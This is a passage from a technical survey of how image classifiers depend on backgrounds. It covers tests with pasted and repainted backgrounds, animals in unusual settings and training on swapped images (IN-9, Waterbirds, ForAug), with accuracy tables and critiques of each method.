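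Accuracy tended to fall with distance on 184 of the 260 backgrounds, but on the other 76 it tended to rise, contrary to the average. Most of the first group are nature scenes, while roads, rooms and other man-made settings are more common in the second. Bersch and colleagues suggest that nature scenes create stronger expectations about what belongs in them, but they haven't tested this. Labelling a scene by its missing object may also contribute, since a living room labelled "television" suits a cat quite well even if the two classes are distant.

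To see where recognition fails, the researchers examined a base-size vision transformer on 75,000 of the images. Most of the extra errors at large distances occurred on images in which few patches carried evidence for the object. In a smaller group, many patches pointed to the right class but the network chose another, although the right class was among its top five in 98.7% of these cases. Choosing the runner-up when the top two scores were close and the runner-up's patches formed a compact cluster raised accuracy by 5.7 points. The researchers set the thresholds for this rule on the same images, so the gain on new ones could be smaller.

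### Backgrounds that are hard for many classifiers

Xiao and colleagues searched for fooling backgrounds with a single network. In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, Karl Li used 40 ImageNet classifiers to test whether backgrounds that are hard for some are also hard for others. He took eight kinds of object and eight kinds of background from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with outlined objects, and pasted objects onto backgrounds to make 100 images for each of the 64 combinations. He then split the classifiers into two halves of similar strength. Using the first half, he searched all 40,320 ways of matching each kind of object with a different kind of background and kept the one with the lowest accuracy. He tested the second half on this pairing, with objects and backgrounds from 1,600 new photographs.

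On the new images, accuracy averaged 50.3% over random pairings and 43.7% on the hardest pairing, a drop of 6.6 points. Both sets contain the same objects and backgrounds and differ only in how these are paired. The table lists the drop for each object.

| Object | Background in the hardest pairing | Drop against random pairings (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | Building | 22.9 |
| Truck | Sea | 13.9 |
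| Bus | Concrete wall | 6.9 |
| Cat | Grass | 6.4 |
| Horse | Snow | 2.6 |
| Dog | Sky | 1.3 |
| Train | Tree | 0.2 |
| Car | Clouds | −1.8 |

Airplanes and trucks account for about 70% of the total. When Li left out those two objects and their two backgrounds, the hardest remaining pairing lowered accuracy by 3.0 points, with a lower bound of 0.6. This did not meet the threshold for transfer he had set in advance, which was a lower bound above 3 points. The evidence that hard pairings transfer therefore comes largely from two pairings.

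A common background can be harder than a rare one. In COCO, 37% of the photographs with an airplane also show a building, while only 2% of those with a truck show the sea. However, Li's building backgrounds are close crops filled almost entirely with one material, unlike a terminal behind a parked plane. None of the 64 combinations reliably beat the same objects on plain grey. In the first half of the classifiers, even airplanes on sky did 5.5 points worse than airplanes on grey. Backgrounds in these images mostly hurt performance, though familiar ones hurt it less.

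The 43.7% and 50.3% are averages over 14 of the 20 classifiers in the second half. Li pasted each object back onto its own photograph and excluded any classifier whose number of correct answers changed by more than 8 out of 800. This check limits only the net change, so a classifier could get 40 images newly wrong and 40 others newly right and still pass. Including all 20 classifiers gives nearly the same drop, 6.5 points. The classifiers that were weakest on ImageNet lost the most, but the hard pairing did not reliably reverse the ranking of any two classifiers.

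### Real scenes, textures and repainted backgrounds

For *ImageNet-BG*, Piekarek and Szyc (2025) placed ImageNet objects on real scenes from the SUN397 collection, on photographs of textures, and on white, black and noise backgrounds. They also collected human judgements of how well the objects transferred to new backgrounds. Popular pre-trained models fell short of human performance, often by a lot. The most robust model, the large convolutional network ConvNeXt-L, still declined by 6.4% on real backgrounds, though cutting and pasting the objects may have caused some of that decline.

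Another way to change a background is to leave the object in place and repaint everything else with an image generator. Malik and colleagues did this in ObjectCompose. Their ImageNet-B images include backgrounds repainted from the object's class name, from an automatic caption of the photograph, or with colours or textures that conflict with the original. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) used 20 classes of these images to compare two classifiers that were not trained on the task. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, picks the label whose text best matches the image. The other classifier is built from the image generator Stable Diffusion 2 and uses the same text encoder as OpenCLIP.

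A generator of this kind learns to remove noise from pictures with the help of a text description. To classify a photograph, Fathi and colleagues add noise ε to a compressed version of it, which gives z_t at noise level t. The generator then predicts the noise once for each candidate label's text c_k, and the classifier picks the label with the smallest average error:

label = argmin_k E[ ‖ε − ε_Θ(z_t, t, c_k)‖² ]

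Here ε_Θ is the generator's prediction, and the average is over 50 noise levels. The error adds up over the whole picture, so a large background strongly affects the choice of label. The table gives the accuracy of both classifiers in percent.

| Background | Diffusion classifier | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.43 | 97.52 |
| Repainted from class name | 96.95 | 99.62 |
| Repainted from caption | 84.95 | 94.48 |
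| Conflicting colour | 76.76 | 92.00 |
| Conflicting texture | 72.38 | 90.10 |
| None | 81.30 | 97.14 |

The diffusion classifier loses 15 points on conflicting colours and 19 on conflicting textures. OpenCLIP loses 5.5 and 7.4 points by Fathi and colleagues' own figures, although they put its loss at about 2. With no background at all (last row), the diffusion classifier loses 10.1 points and OpenCLIP only 0.4. OpenCLIP therefore hardly needed the backgrounds of these photographs, and its losses elsewhere must come mostly from backgrounds that mislead or distract. Fathi and colleagues found similar trends with the newer Stable Diffusion 3.

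Both classifiers are more accurate when a generator repaints the background from the class name than on the original photographs. A fitting scene can help, but a generator given the word "goldfish" may also paint something fish-like into the water. Accuracy alone is not enough to tell which of these explains the gain.

### Animals in uncommon places

Unedited photographs avoid the traces that cutting, pasting and repainting leave. The best-known test using them is CounterAnimal, which Wang, Lin and colleagues released in 2024 to examine CLIP models. Nauen and colleagues use it to test networks trained on swapped images. According to *SwordBench* (2026), it contains photographs of 45 kinds of animal from iNaturalist, an app for sharing wildlife sightings, and its makers removed poor or ambiguous photographs by hand. One part shows the animals in typical surroundings, such as polar bears on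 snow, and the other shows them in uncommon ones, such as polar bears on grass.

Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, found that a large CLIP model scored 15.0 points lower on the uncommon photographs. To test how much of this gap the backgrounds explain, they used a segmentation model to split each photograph into objects, then put each object on grey, cropped the picture around it and enlarged the result. They kept the version to which CLIP gave the true label the highest probability. This requires knowing the true label in advance, so it works as a measurement but not as a practical classifier. The gap shrank to 8.5 points, though it should have vanished if backgrounds were the whole problem. Selecting the object without the true label gave a similar gap of 8.8 points.

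Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the uncommon photographs are about 8–10 points harder for reasons other than their backgrounds. A polar bear on summer ground may have a dirty coat, lie in a different posture or be farther from the camera. The 6.5 points that disappeared are only a rough estimate of the background's share. Cropping also enlarges distant animals, which could make that share look too large. But if the segmentation model does worse in unusual scenes, some of the remaining gap comes from bad outlines. Rubinstein and colleagues also cite AlphaCLIP, a CLIP variant that takes the mask as an extra input, whose gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. That result is weak evidence about the effect of removing backgrounds, because AlphaCLIP still receives the whole photograph.

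### Patches from farm photographs

Dalal, Okonoda and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification*, trained four convolutional networks on each of eight collections of plant photographs. They then took patches of 20 by 20 pixels from the corners and centre of each unedited test photograph, enlarged them to full size, and tested the networks on them. Most patches contain mainly soil, sky or other plants. The networks scored as follows on the four collections where patches gave the best results.

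| Collection | Classes | Full images | Patches | Random guessing | Patches with classes balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeedCrop | 2 | 92.2% | 91.1% | 50.0% | two networks at chance, two above |
| OpenSprayer | 2 | 93.4% | 70.2% | 50.0% | all four above chance |
| DeepWeeds | 9 | 68.1% | 51.7% | 11.1% | close to chance |
| Cassava | 5 | 71.3% | 33.6% | 20.0% | two networks near chance, two above |

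The WeedCrop result may not show that the networks need hardly any of the picture, because random guessing is the wrong baseline when one class is much larger than the other. Dalal and colleagues report that random guesses on WeedCrop score 38.7% on macro F1, a measure that weights both classes equally. The formula for macro F1 then implies that about 93% of the test images belong to one class. A network that always chose that class would be about 93% accurate, slightly above the four networks' average on full images. With the classes balanced, InceptionV3 and ResNet50V2 had an accuracy near 50%, precision near 25% and F1 near 33% on patches, which is what a network giving one constant answer would score. DenseNet121 and VGG16 stayed above chance, but the balanced set was probably small, at around 80 images if the 93% is right, and the researchers drew it only once.

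OpenSprayer is the strongest case, because accuracy on its patches stayed well above chance in all four networks after balancing. But these patches may not be pure background. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that a corner patch can include some leaves when the weed fills much of the frame. Accuracy was no better than chance on patches from PlantDoc and a set of 102 flower species, and 6 to 8 points above chance on patches from the remaining two collections, sugarcane and PlantVillage.

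### Where edited and unedited images agree

Pasting an object onto a new background keeps the object the same but adds editing errors. Unedited photographs avoid those errors, but the animal's pose, its size in the frame and the lighting change along with the scene. The two kinds of error are largely independent, so a finding that appears in both kinds of test is more credible than one that appears in only one.

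Both kinds of test show that accuracy falls when an object appears in surroundings unusual for it, and the drop is moderate once researchers allow for other causes. Bersch and colleagues found a drop of 9.9 points over the full range of distances, and CLIP's drop on CounterAnimal was roughly 6.5 points. These numbers come from different comparisons, so their similar size may be a coincidence. The patch test supports only the weaker claim that some networks can use a plant's surroundings. It doesn't measure how much they rely on those surroundings when the plant is in view.

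The tests also show that the loss of accuracy is concentrated in particular classes and is similar across networks. Li found this with pasted airplanes and trucks. Wang, Lin and colleagues reported that CounterAnimal photographs that are hard for some CLIP models are also hard for others. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) found the same pattern in 89 models by sorting each class's photographs by how strongly a misleading cue appears in them and comparing accuracy between the two ends. The class-by-class gaps had a correlation of 0.69 for an average pair of models, so one model's gaps predict about half of the variation between classes in another's. Replacing one network with another will therefore often leave the same classes weak.

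## Training on swapped images alone

Changing the training images is a more direct remedy for background reliance than changing the network. Xiao and colleagues trained a separate ResNet-50 from scratch on each altered version of the ImageNet-9 training set, with no unaltered photographs mixed in, and then tested every network on every version. Each network trained for 200 passes through 45,405 images, in batches of 256, with random cropping, flipping and colour changes. They also trained a ResNet-50 with the same settings on IN-9L, the larger set of unaltered photographs.

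Each row of the table is one trained network, and the figures are accuracies in percent.

| Trained on | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Mixed-Next | Only-FG | Only-BG-T | BG-Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.95 | 73.80 | 53.58 | 48.77 | 63.23 | 40.54 | 20.2 |
| Mixed-Same | 75.01 | 74.40 | 51.36 | 45.41 | 61.65 | 41.58 | 23.0 |
| Mixed-Rand | 73.23 | 71.33 | 71.53 | 71.09 | 74.89 | 14.62 | −0.2 |
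| Mixed-Next | 52.32 | 48.49 | 53.28 | 78.07 | 59.60 | 8.22 | −4.8 |
| Only-FG | 54.62 | 47.63 | 35.88 | 33.04 | 84.20 | 22.59 | 11.8 |
| IN-9L | 96.32 | 89.90 | 75.60 | 71.21 | 84.12 | 43.60 | 14.3 |

Differences of a point or two between these accuracies mean little. With 4,050 test images, most of the accuracies have a standard error of 0.5 to 0.8 points. Xiao and colleagues also report no repeat runs, so the table doesn't show how much two trainings on the same images would differ.

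### What random backgrounds gain

A network trained on Original loses 20.2 percentage points of accuracy when the background stops matching the object, while one trained on Mixed-Rand loses none. Training on Mixed-Rand instead of Original raises accuracy on Mixed-Rand from 53.6% to 71.5%. On Mixed-Next, where the background always belongs to another class, accuracy rises from 48.8% to 71.1%. On Only-FG, which has no background, it rises from 63.2% to 74.9%. Accuracy on backgrounds without objects drops from 40.5% to 14.6%; guessing would give 11.1%.

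Across the five test sets that contain the object, accuracy varies by at most 3.8 points for the network trained on Mixed-Rand and by 37 points for the network trained on Original.

Familiarity with the rough edges and tiled scenery of pasted images explains almost none of the Mixed-Rand network's gain over the Original network, which was trained without such images. The Mixed-Same network was also trained on pasted images, but with backgrounds that still matched the class. It scores 51.4% on Mixed-Rand, slightly below the Original network, and only 0.6 points above it on Mixed-Same. The Mixed-Rand network scores 20 points higher than the Mixed-Same network on random backgrounds because its training broke the link between background and class.

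It is less clear whether the network trained on swapped images has learned more about objects or has only stopped using backgrounds. The rise on Only-FG suggests that it has learned more about objects, since neither network was trained on black backgrounds. But removing the background also hurts a network that relies on it, so part of the 11.7-point rise may come from the Original network failing to make full use of what it learned about objects.

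No-FG blacks out the object along its outline, while Only-BG-B covers it with a black rectangle, so a network that can use outlines should be more accurate on No-FG. Accuracy on No-FG is higher by 11.4 points for the Mixed-Rand network and 9.3 for the Original network, which suggests that training on swapped images added little to the network's use of shape. The difference is 21.8 points for the IN-9L network. The comparison is rough, because a silhouette also leaves more of the background visible than a rectangle does.

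Xiao and colleagues also show saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a network's answer. The Mixed-Rand network's maps highlight more of the object, but the paper shows maps for only two photographs.

### What it costs on ordinary photographs

On unaltered photographs, accuracy falls from 85.95% to 73.23%, so the error rate nearly doubles. This looks like the loss expected from the cow-and-camel example when a classifier stops using a useful clue.

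Most of the 12.7-point drop in accuracy on Original seems to come from something other than the loss of useful backgrounds. Mixed-Same images have backgrounds from the right class, and the network trained on them does use those backgrounds, since it gets 41.6% on backgrounds alone. Yet it scores only 75.01% on Original, so about 10.9 of the 12.7 points are lost even when the background still predicts the class. The remaining 1.8 points are the difference between the Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand networks. The standard error of that difference is close to one point, before allowing for variation between training runs.

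Testing both networks on Mixed-Same gives a better estimate of the accuracy lost by not relying on backgrounds, because all the training and test images are then pasted and the test backgrounds match the objects' classes. The Mixed-Rand network scores 3.1 points lower, a difference of about three standard errors. This loss is small compared with the 20-point gain on random backgrounds. It is also a net loss, because the Mixed-Rand network is 13 points more accurate than the Mixed-Same network on objects against black, which makes up for some of the lost help from backgrounds.

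Several things could explain the 10.9-point loss. Pasting leaves hard edges and repeated strips of background that ordinary photographs don't have. GrabCut makes mistakes, and Xiao and colleagues removed the bad cutouts by hand only from the test images, so some training pictures labelled "dog" probably show half a dog or a patch of lawn. A background from the right class can also have the wrong scale, light and shadows for the particular object.

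The table narrows down these causes but can't separate them. The Mixed-Same network does about equally well on unedited photographs (75.0%) and pasted ones (74.4%), which suggests that unedited photographs don't simply confuse it. The Original network scores 73.8% on Mixed-Same. Accuracy is about 74–75% when the training images, the test images or both are pasted onto backgrounds of the same class, and 11 points higher when neither set is pasted. Most likely, pasting destroys information, such as a pair of legs or the match between a fish and the water around it, and a network has to see this information in training before it can use it.

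Bad masks probably hurt Mixed-Rand more than Mixed-Same. If GrabCut misses the dog and cuts out a piece of lawn, the Mixed-Same image still has a background typical of dog photos, so the label "dog" is plausible. The same mistake in Mixed-Rand could put the piece of lawn on a reef, and nothing in the image would support the label. Wrong labels may therefore account for some of the two- or three-point gap between the networks.

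The size of the training set matters too. All the altered versions have the same number of images, so swapping backgrounds added none. Random pairing could put each of the 45,405 objects on tens of thousands of backgrounds, but Xiao and colleagues trained their network on one fixed set of pairings 200 times, which left most of the possible variety unused.

Whether swapped training is worthwhile depends on how often backgrounds mislead the classifier in use. Suppose a fraction q of the images resemble Mixed-Rand and the rest resemble Original. The ordinary network then scores 85.95 − 32.37q and the swapped one 73.23 − 1.70q, so they are equal when q is about 41%. This estimate favors the swapped network, because 12 of the 32 points that the ordinary network loses come from pasting, which doesn't affect real photographs with odd backgrounds. If only the 20.2 points of the BG-Gap count, the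 break-even point is above 60%. Few uses of a classifier involve that many mismatched scenes, so on this evidence swapped training alone makes sense mainly when rare mistakes on unusual backgrounds do much more harm than common ones.

### Backgrounds that mismatch by rule

Random pairing works because the background then carries no information about the class. Mixed-Next also breaks the natural link between class and background in every picture, but it replaces that link with an equally reliable artificial one, since dogs always appear on bird backgrounds and birds on vehicle backgrounds.

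The Mixed-Next network learned the false link, which is why its BG-Gap is negative. It scores 78.1% on new Mixed-Next images, 6.5 points more than the Mixed-Rand network scores on Mixed-Rand images. On Original photographs it scores 52.3%, about 21 points below the Mixed-Rand network. The clearest sign of the false link is its 8.2% accuracy on tiled backgrounds with no object, well below the 11.1% expected from guessing. It does worse than chance because it has learned to associate bird scenery with "dog" and reptile scenery with "vehicle", so it tends to give a wrong answer when it recognises a scene.

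A network trained only on swapped images could not have reached 100% accuracy by inferring the label from the background, even though the background's class determines the label exactly. It would still have to recognise which class the background came from, and a network that Xiao and colleagues trained on tiled backgrounds alone did so only 50.3% of the time.

Drawing each donor background at random from the other eight classes, and never from the object's own, would make every training image a mismatch. Dog scenery would then appear behind every kind of object except dogs. Guessing the class from the background alone would be right 12.5% of the time, barely above the 11.1% expected by chance, but a network could still learn that dog scenery rules out a dog, when in ordinary photographs it makes a dog more likely. To make object and background independent, the draw has to include the object's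 own class.

### Black backgrounds

Leaving the background black also removes the link, and it gives the best result on isolated objects. The Only-FG network correctly classifies 84.2% of new objects on black backgrounds, compared with 74.9% for the Mixed-Rand network. But the Only-FG network is much less accurate when there is scenery behind the object, scoring 35.9% on Mixed-Rand and 54.6% on Original.

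When the background is black, the object is everything that isn't black, so the network never has to find it. The network therefore gets no practice at working out which parts of an image to use and which to ignore, as it would with random backgrounds. The AlexNet that Zhu and colleagues trained on object crops had a similar problem with whole photographs.

The Only-FG network also has a BG-Gap of 11.8 points, which is odd because it wasn't trained on natural scenes and shouldn't know which backgrounds go with which classes. One possible explanation is that the training masks weren't cleaned, so many of the cutouts probably kept some grass or water around the edges, and the network could have learned from these scraps. That would also give it a clue on the background-only images besides the size of the covered area. Another explanation is that the tiled patch in a donor background shows roughly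 how large the removed object was. On Mixed-Same, that object belonged to the same class as the pasted one, so its size supports the right answer. Under either explanation, a network can have a BG-Gap without learning about scenery in the normal way, particularly if it is unsure of most of its answers and easily switches between classes.

### More photographs instead of swapped ones

The last row of the table weakens the case for swapping. The network trained on four times as many ordinary photographs scores 75.6% on Mixed-Rand, 4.1 points above the network trained on Mixed-Rand. It also scores higher on Mixed-Same, Only-FG and Original, and ties on Mixed-Next (71.2% against 71.1%). On black backgrounds it matches the network trained only on such images (84.1% against 84.2%). It still depends on the background much more than the Mixed-Rand network does, with a BG-Gap of 14.3 points and 43.6%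 accuracy on backgrounds alone, but it recognises objects so much better that it doesn't fall behind that network on any test set that contains the object.

The comparison between methods isn't fair, because the IN-9L network had four times the data and, with the same number of passes, about four times as many training steps. Xiao and colleagues couldn't make it fairer by swapping backgrounds across all of IN-9L, because some of its photographs lack the bounding boxes that GrabCut needs to start. Later researchers made masks for much larger collections and mixed swapped images with unaltered ones. The row does show that the BG-Gap and accuracy on mismatched backgrounds can rank two networks in opposite orders. The IN-9L network is the better choice for someone who needs the most correct answers on random backgrounds, despite its larger gap.

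Adversarial training, in which the network trains on images with small pixel changes chosen to fool it, was another remedy that barely moved the gap for Xiao and colleagues, and it may even widen it. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) compares twenty adversarially trained ResNets with two ordinary ones and finds that the adversarially trained networks lose more accuracy when the background no longer matches the object, on both IN-9 and Waterbirds. One possible reason is that small pixel changes easily disturb fine details such as fur and feathers but leave the broad colours of a scene intact, which makes the scene a more reliable clue during this training.

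### Retraining only the last layer

Xiao and colleagues trained their networks from scratch on swapped images, so the networks learned what dogs and fish look like only from flawed cutouts. A network trained on ordinary photographs may already have learned what objects look like and merely rely too much on backgrounds. If so, a few swapped images might be enough to correct that reliance.

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 to separate land birds from water birds on the Waterbirds dataset, with 95% of the training birds on the matching kind of background. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8%. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds. When every training bird was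 on the matching background, worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on the normal test images but 94% on grey, so the network had still learned to tell the birds apart.

They also found that a network's score for each class on a full Waterbirds picture is close to the sum of its scores on the bird alone and the background alone. So a network can recognise a duck and still answer wrongly because the forest behind it raises the "land bird" score more than the duck raises the "water bird" score.

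Kirichenko and colleagues freeze a trained network's earlier layers and refit only the last layer, using ordinary logistic regression on a small held-out set of images in which the background doesn't predict the class. For networks trained on ImageNet, they refit the last layer on Mixed-Rand images, either alone or together with original images, and report that reliance on backgrounds fell significantly after a few minutes of training on one graphics processor.

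It is unclear how far this applies to Xiao and colleagues' networks. Their Original network's accuracy drops from 86% to 63% when the background is replaced with black, which doesn't suggest excellent hidden knowledge of objects. It was trained on only 45,405 images, whereas the Waterbirds network was first trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million. Kirichenko and colleagues do find usable knowledge in small networks without such pretraining, using images that stack two unrelated pictures, one easy to recognise and one harder. But when the easy picture always predicts the label and the harder one is a photograph of a car or truck, the network learns much less about the harder one, and reweighting recovers less.

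Pretraining also makes training on black or grey backgrounds less harmful. The Waterbirds network trained only on grey backgrounds has a worst-group accuracy of 75.2% on real scenes, about the same as with ordinary training, whereas the Only-FG network on IN-9 did far worse than ordinary training on scenes of any kind. The tasks differ in many ways, including having two classes instead of nine, but a network that has already learned to recognise forests and lakes is less likely to mistake them for part of the bird.

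*On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (2025) found something similar for concept embeddings. A concept embedding is a direction among a trained network's internal values that stands for one concept, such as "cow", and researchers fit it from labelled examples. Embeddings fitted on randomised backgrounds did better on randomised test images and lost little or nothing on ordinary ones. The improvement was largest for concepts such as cow, dog, dining table, motorbike and person. Fitting them doesn't change the network, so its features still came from ordinary photographs. This fits the view that much of the 12.7-point drop on IN-9 came from learning features on pasted pictures, but the study tested concepts in other images, so it can't confirm this for IN-9.

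### Keeping the originals and removing the object

Another way to keep the information in ordinary photographs is to leave them in the training set, but this makes the background useful again in some of the images. Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, keep the originals and counter this problem with two kinds of generated image, using human annotations such as bounding boxes to tell which pixels belong to the object.

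One kind of generated image, such as a background swap, keeps the object and the label but changes the background. The other kind, the counterfactual image, keeps the background and removes the object by infilling. For example, a photograph of a trout in a river becomes one of just the river, which the network should no longer classify as "fish".

A counterfactual image has no correct label among the nine classes, only one that is now wrong, so the usual training penalty doesn't fit. Write p_y(x) for the probability that the network gives to label y on image x, x̃ for the image with a changed background and x° for the image with the object removed. In its simplest form, an objective that uses all three kinds of image is

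−log p_y(x) − log p_y(x̃) − log(1 − p_y(x°))

and training tries to make it small. The first two terms are small when the network is confident in the right label. The last is small when the network gives little probability to the label of the object that is no longer there. If the network still says "fish" with 90% probability on the empty river, the last term is 2.3. At 50% it is 0.69, and at 11%, which is a plain guess among nine classes, it is 0.12. The penalty therefore falls mainly on networks that confidently read the class from the scene.

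The network trained on Original classifies 40.5% of tiled backgrounds correctly, which the last term penalizes. Training on Mixed-Rand alone lowered the figure to 14.6% without any object-free images. Once the originals are back in the training set, river backgrounds are again correlated with the fish label in part of the data, and the counterfactual images train the network against relying on that correlation.

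Swapped images need not stop a network from using context where it helps. A network could learn to use a river as evidence when the picture contains a blurred, fish-like shape, and to ignore the river when no object is there. That would be close to the fallback rule, which worked best on ordinary photographs in the cow-and-camel example.

The method depends heavily on the infilling. If the filled area looks artificial, the network can satisfy the last term by learning that a smooth patch means "not a fish", while still relying on rivers in other images. If the infilling is very good, it may add something that belongs to the class, and training then penalizes the network for a correct answer. Objects the annotators missed, such as a second trout without a box, cause the same problem. Xiao and colleagues removed such cases from their test images by hand, which is hardly practical for a large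 training set.

Chang and colleagues tested several kinds of infilling on IN-9, Waterbirds and camera-trap photographs, with three training runs each. They report higher accuracy than earlier methods when the misleading link between background and label breaks. They left swapped backgrounds out of training on IN-9 because, they reasoned, a network trained on them would have an unfair advantage in a test that also uses them. The same objection applies to part of the Mixed-Rand row in Xiao and colleagues' table, where one procedure produced both the training and test images. The result for Xiao and colleagues' Mixed-Same network partly answers this objection, since training on pasted images barely improved its accuracy.

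Chang and colleagues report results for swapped backgrounds only on the camera-trap images. A camera trap is a fixed camera that photographs passing wildlife, so the same trees and ground recur across its pictures, and a network can easily learn which animals visit which camera. This makes camera traps a natural place to try swapping backgrounds. The test images are ordinary photographs with their original backgrounds.

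## Adding swapped images to full-scale training

Nauen and colleagues used ForAug to swap backgrounds across all of ImageNet, keeping the original photographs in the training mix. Their masks don't require bounding boxes, which had limited Xiao and colleagues to IN-9. ForAug is an augmentation, a procedure that randomly alters training images so that the network rarely gets the same picture twice. It changes each object's size and position as well as its background, so it is harder to tell what the swap itself contributes.

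### Preparing the objects and backgrounds

The first stage runs once, before any training. For each photograph, Nauen and colleagues prompt the segmentation model Grounded SAM with the class name and a broader category, for example "a sorrel, a type of horse". The broader category helps because the model may not recognize "sorrel" but does recognize "horse". They take these categories from WordNet and move up to broader ones, such as "equine", to collect up to three different masks per photograph. An infilling model, LaMa, then fills the hole left in the photograph, so each mask yields a cutout (fg) and an infilled background (bg).

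To choose among the pairs, they use six classifiers that had ordinary training on ImageNet. Let c be the photograph's true class, and let P(c | fg) and P(c | bg) be the average probabilities that the six give to c for the cutout on grey and for the infilled background. The score is

score = log P(c | fg) + log(1 − P(c | bg)) + λ·log(1 − |size(fg)/size(bg) − ε|)

with λ = 2 and ε = 0.1, values that the researchers found by a search on hand-annotated examples. The first term is high when the cutout reveals the class, and the second when the background doesn't. The third is highest when the cutout has a tenth of the background's area, and it penalises very large masks heavily. With made-up numbers for a photograph of a dog on a sofa, the scores come out like this:

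| Mask | P(c \| fg) | P(c \| bg) | Relative size | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 | −1.02 |
| Whole dog | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.30 | −0.72 |
| Dog and sofa | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.70 | −2.02 |

The whole dog wins. The head alone leaves a recognisable dog's body in the background, and the dog with its sofa is too big.

The second term may favour masks that include some of the scenery with the object. The six classifiers can also recognise a class from its scenery, so a mask that removes the branch along with the bird lowers P(c | bg) and can score better than one that removes only the bird. The branch then counts as foreground and moves with the bird to each new background, which preserves a little of the original link between class and scene.

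The masks are fairly good, with 91.0% of the masked area in ImageNet's validation photographs lying inside the boxes that annotators drew. They miss objects more often when a picture contains several. With one annotated object, the mask covers at least 5% of the box in 98.2% of cases, but with four objects, it covers that much of only 66.8% of the boxes. A missed object stays in the background, and another class's cutout may later appear beside it. Masks can also include too much. For "busby", a tall fur hat, they often include the person wearing it.

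Grounded SAM sometimes marks almost the whole picture as the object, so the infilled background is almost entirely generated. Discarding backgrounds that are 80% or more infilled removes these cases. Every class keeps some of its backgrounds, and the most affected class, "odometer", keeps 30%.

This stage processes about 5,340 images per hour on one Nvidia H100 processor, so ImageNet takes roughly 240 processor-hours, or about 30 hours on a machine with eight H100s. That is twice the processor time needed to train a base-size transformer once, but the stage only has to run once per dataset. Attentive Eraser, the other infilling model tested, is about 14 times slower. The stored cutouts and backgrounds take up 73 GB on top of ImageNet's 147 GB.

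### Building each training image

The second stage runs during training. In every pass through the data, ForAug uses each cutout once and draws a new background for it. Nauen and colleagues tried drawing from the object's own infilled background, from backgrounds of its class, or from backgrounds of all classes. The main results use backgrounds from all classes.

ForAug bases the object's new size on both photographs. Suppose a cow filled 40% of its original photograph, and the object removed from the background photograph had filled 10% of that one. ForAug picks the cow's new size at random from the range between these two values, widened by 30% at each end, so the cow fills between 7% and 52% of the new image. It then places the cow at a random position and slightly blurs the edge of the cutout, by a random amount, to hide the cut.

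The network gets the original photograph with probability p and a swapped image otherwise. The researchers raise p along a cosine curve during training. If p ran from 0 to 1, about half of all training images would be swapped. Ordinary photographs make the background useful again, as in the cow-and-camel example. Most of the images late in training are ordinary photographs, so only a test can show how much the network still relies on backgrounds.

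The usual augmentations come last, after the pasting, which runs on the CPU. With pasting, one training step of a base-size transformer takes 534 milliseconds instead of 528.

### Accuracy on ordinary photographs

Nauen and colleagues trained every network three times with ForAug and three times without, and tested them on ImageNet's unaltered validation photographs. They combined ForAug with five recipes of other augmentations. The basic recipe crops, flips and recolours the pictures. RandAugment applies a random series of stronger changes, and 3-Augment adds greyscale, blur and inverted tones. MixUp blends two whole pictures, while CutMix pastes a rectangle from one onto the other, and both also mix the pictures' labels. The table shows accuracy in percent, without and with ForAug, for vision transformers (ViT) of three sizes.

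| Other augmentation | ViT-S (small) | ViT-B (base) | ViT-L (large) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 71.9 → 75.7 | 69.5 → 75.5 | 68.3 → 73.1 |
| RandAugment | 76.3 → 78.0 | 75.5 → 77.8 | 74.7 → 78.0 |
| 3-Augment with CutMix | 79.1 → 81.4 | 77.6 → 81.1 | 75.3 → 79.8 |
| Basic with MixUp and CutMix | 79.8 → 79.8 | 78.6 → 81.6 | 78.1 → 81.0 |
| RandAugment with MixUp and CutMix | 80.1 → 80.0 | 81.9 → 81.9 | 79.3 → 82.4 |

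Their comparison of ten models includes three ViTs from the third row and three models from the last row, labeled DeiT-S, DeiT-B and DeiT-L. A DeiT is a ViT trained with a different recipe, so the ten models cover only seven architectures. The other four models used 3-Augment. Swin-Ti rose from 77.9% to 79.7% and Swin-S from 79.4% to 80.6%. Both are transformers that exchange information within local windows. ResNet-50 rose from 78.3% to 78.8% and ResNet-101 from 79.4% to 80.4%.

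No network lost more than 0.1 points of accuracy on ordinary photographs, whereas swapped training on IN-9 lowered accuracy by 12.7 points. Most of that difference probably comes from keeping the original photographs in the mix, since a ViT-S trained without them in Nauen and colleagues' ablations reached only 68.7%, about ten points below ordinary training. ForAug also has better masks and more photographs than Xiao and colleagues had, and it recombines objects and backgrounds in every pass through the data.

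The gains depend heavily on the baseline. For ViT-S, ForAug adds 1.7 to 3.8 points in the three recipes without MixUp and nothing in the two with it. Nauen and colleagues think strong augmentation already uses a small network's full capacity to learn. A stricter comparison uses the best recipe for each model size with and without ForAug, since users can choose their recipe. Accuracy then rises from 80.1% to 81.4% for ViT-S but stays at 81.9% for ViT-B. ForAug's headline gain of 6.0 points is on the basic ViT-B recipe, and it doesn't improve accuracy for someone already using the strongest one. For ViT-L, accuracy rises from 79.3% to 82.4%, but the result without ForAug has a standard deviation of 2.3 points across its three runs.

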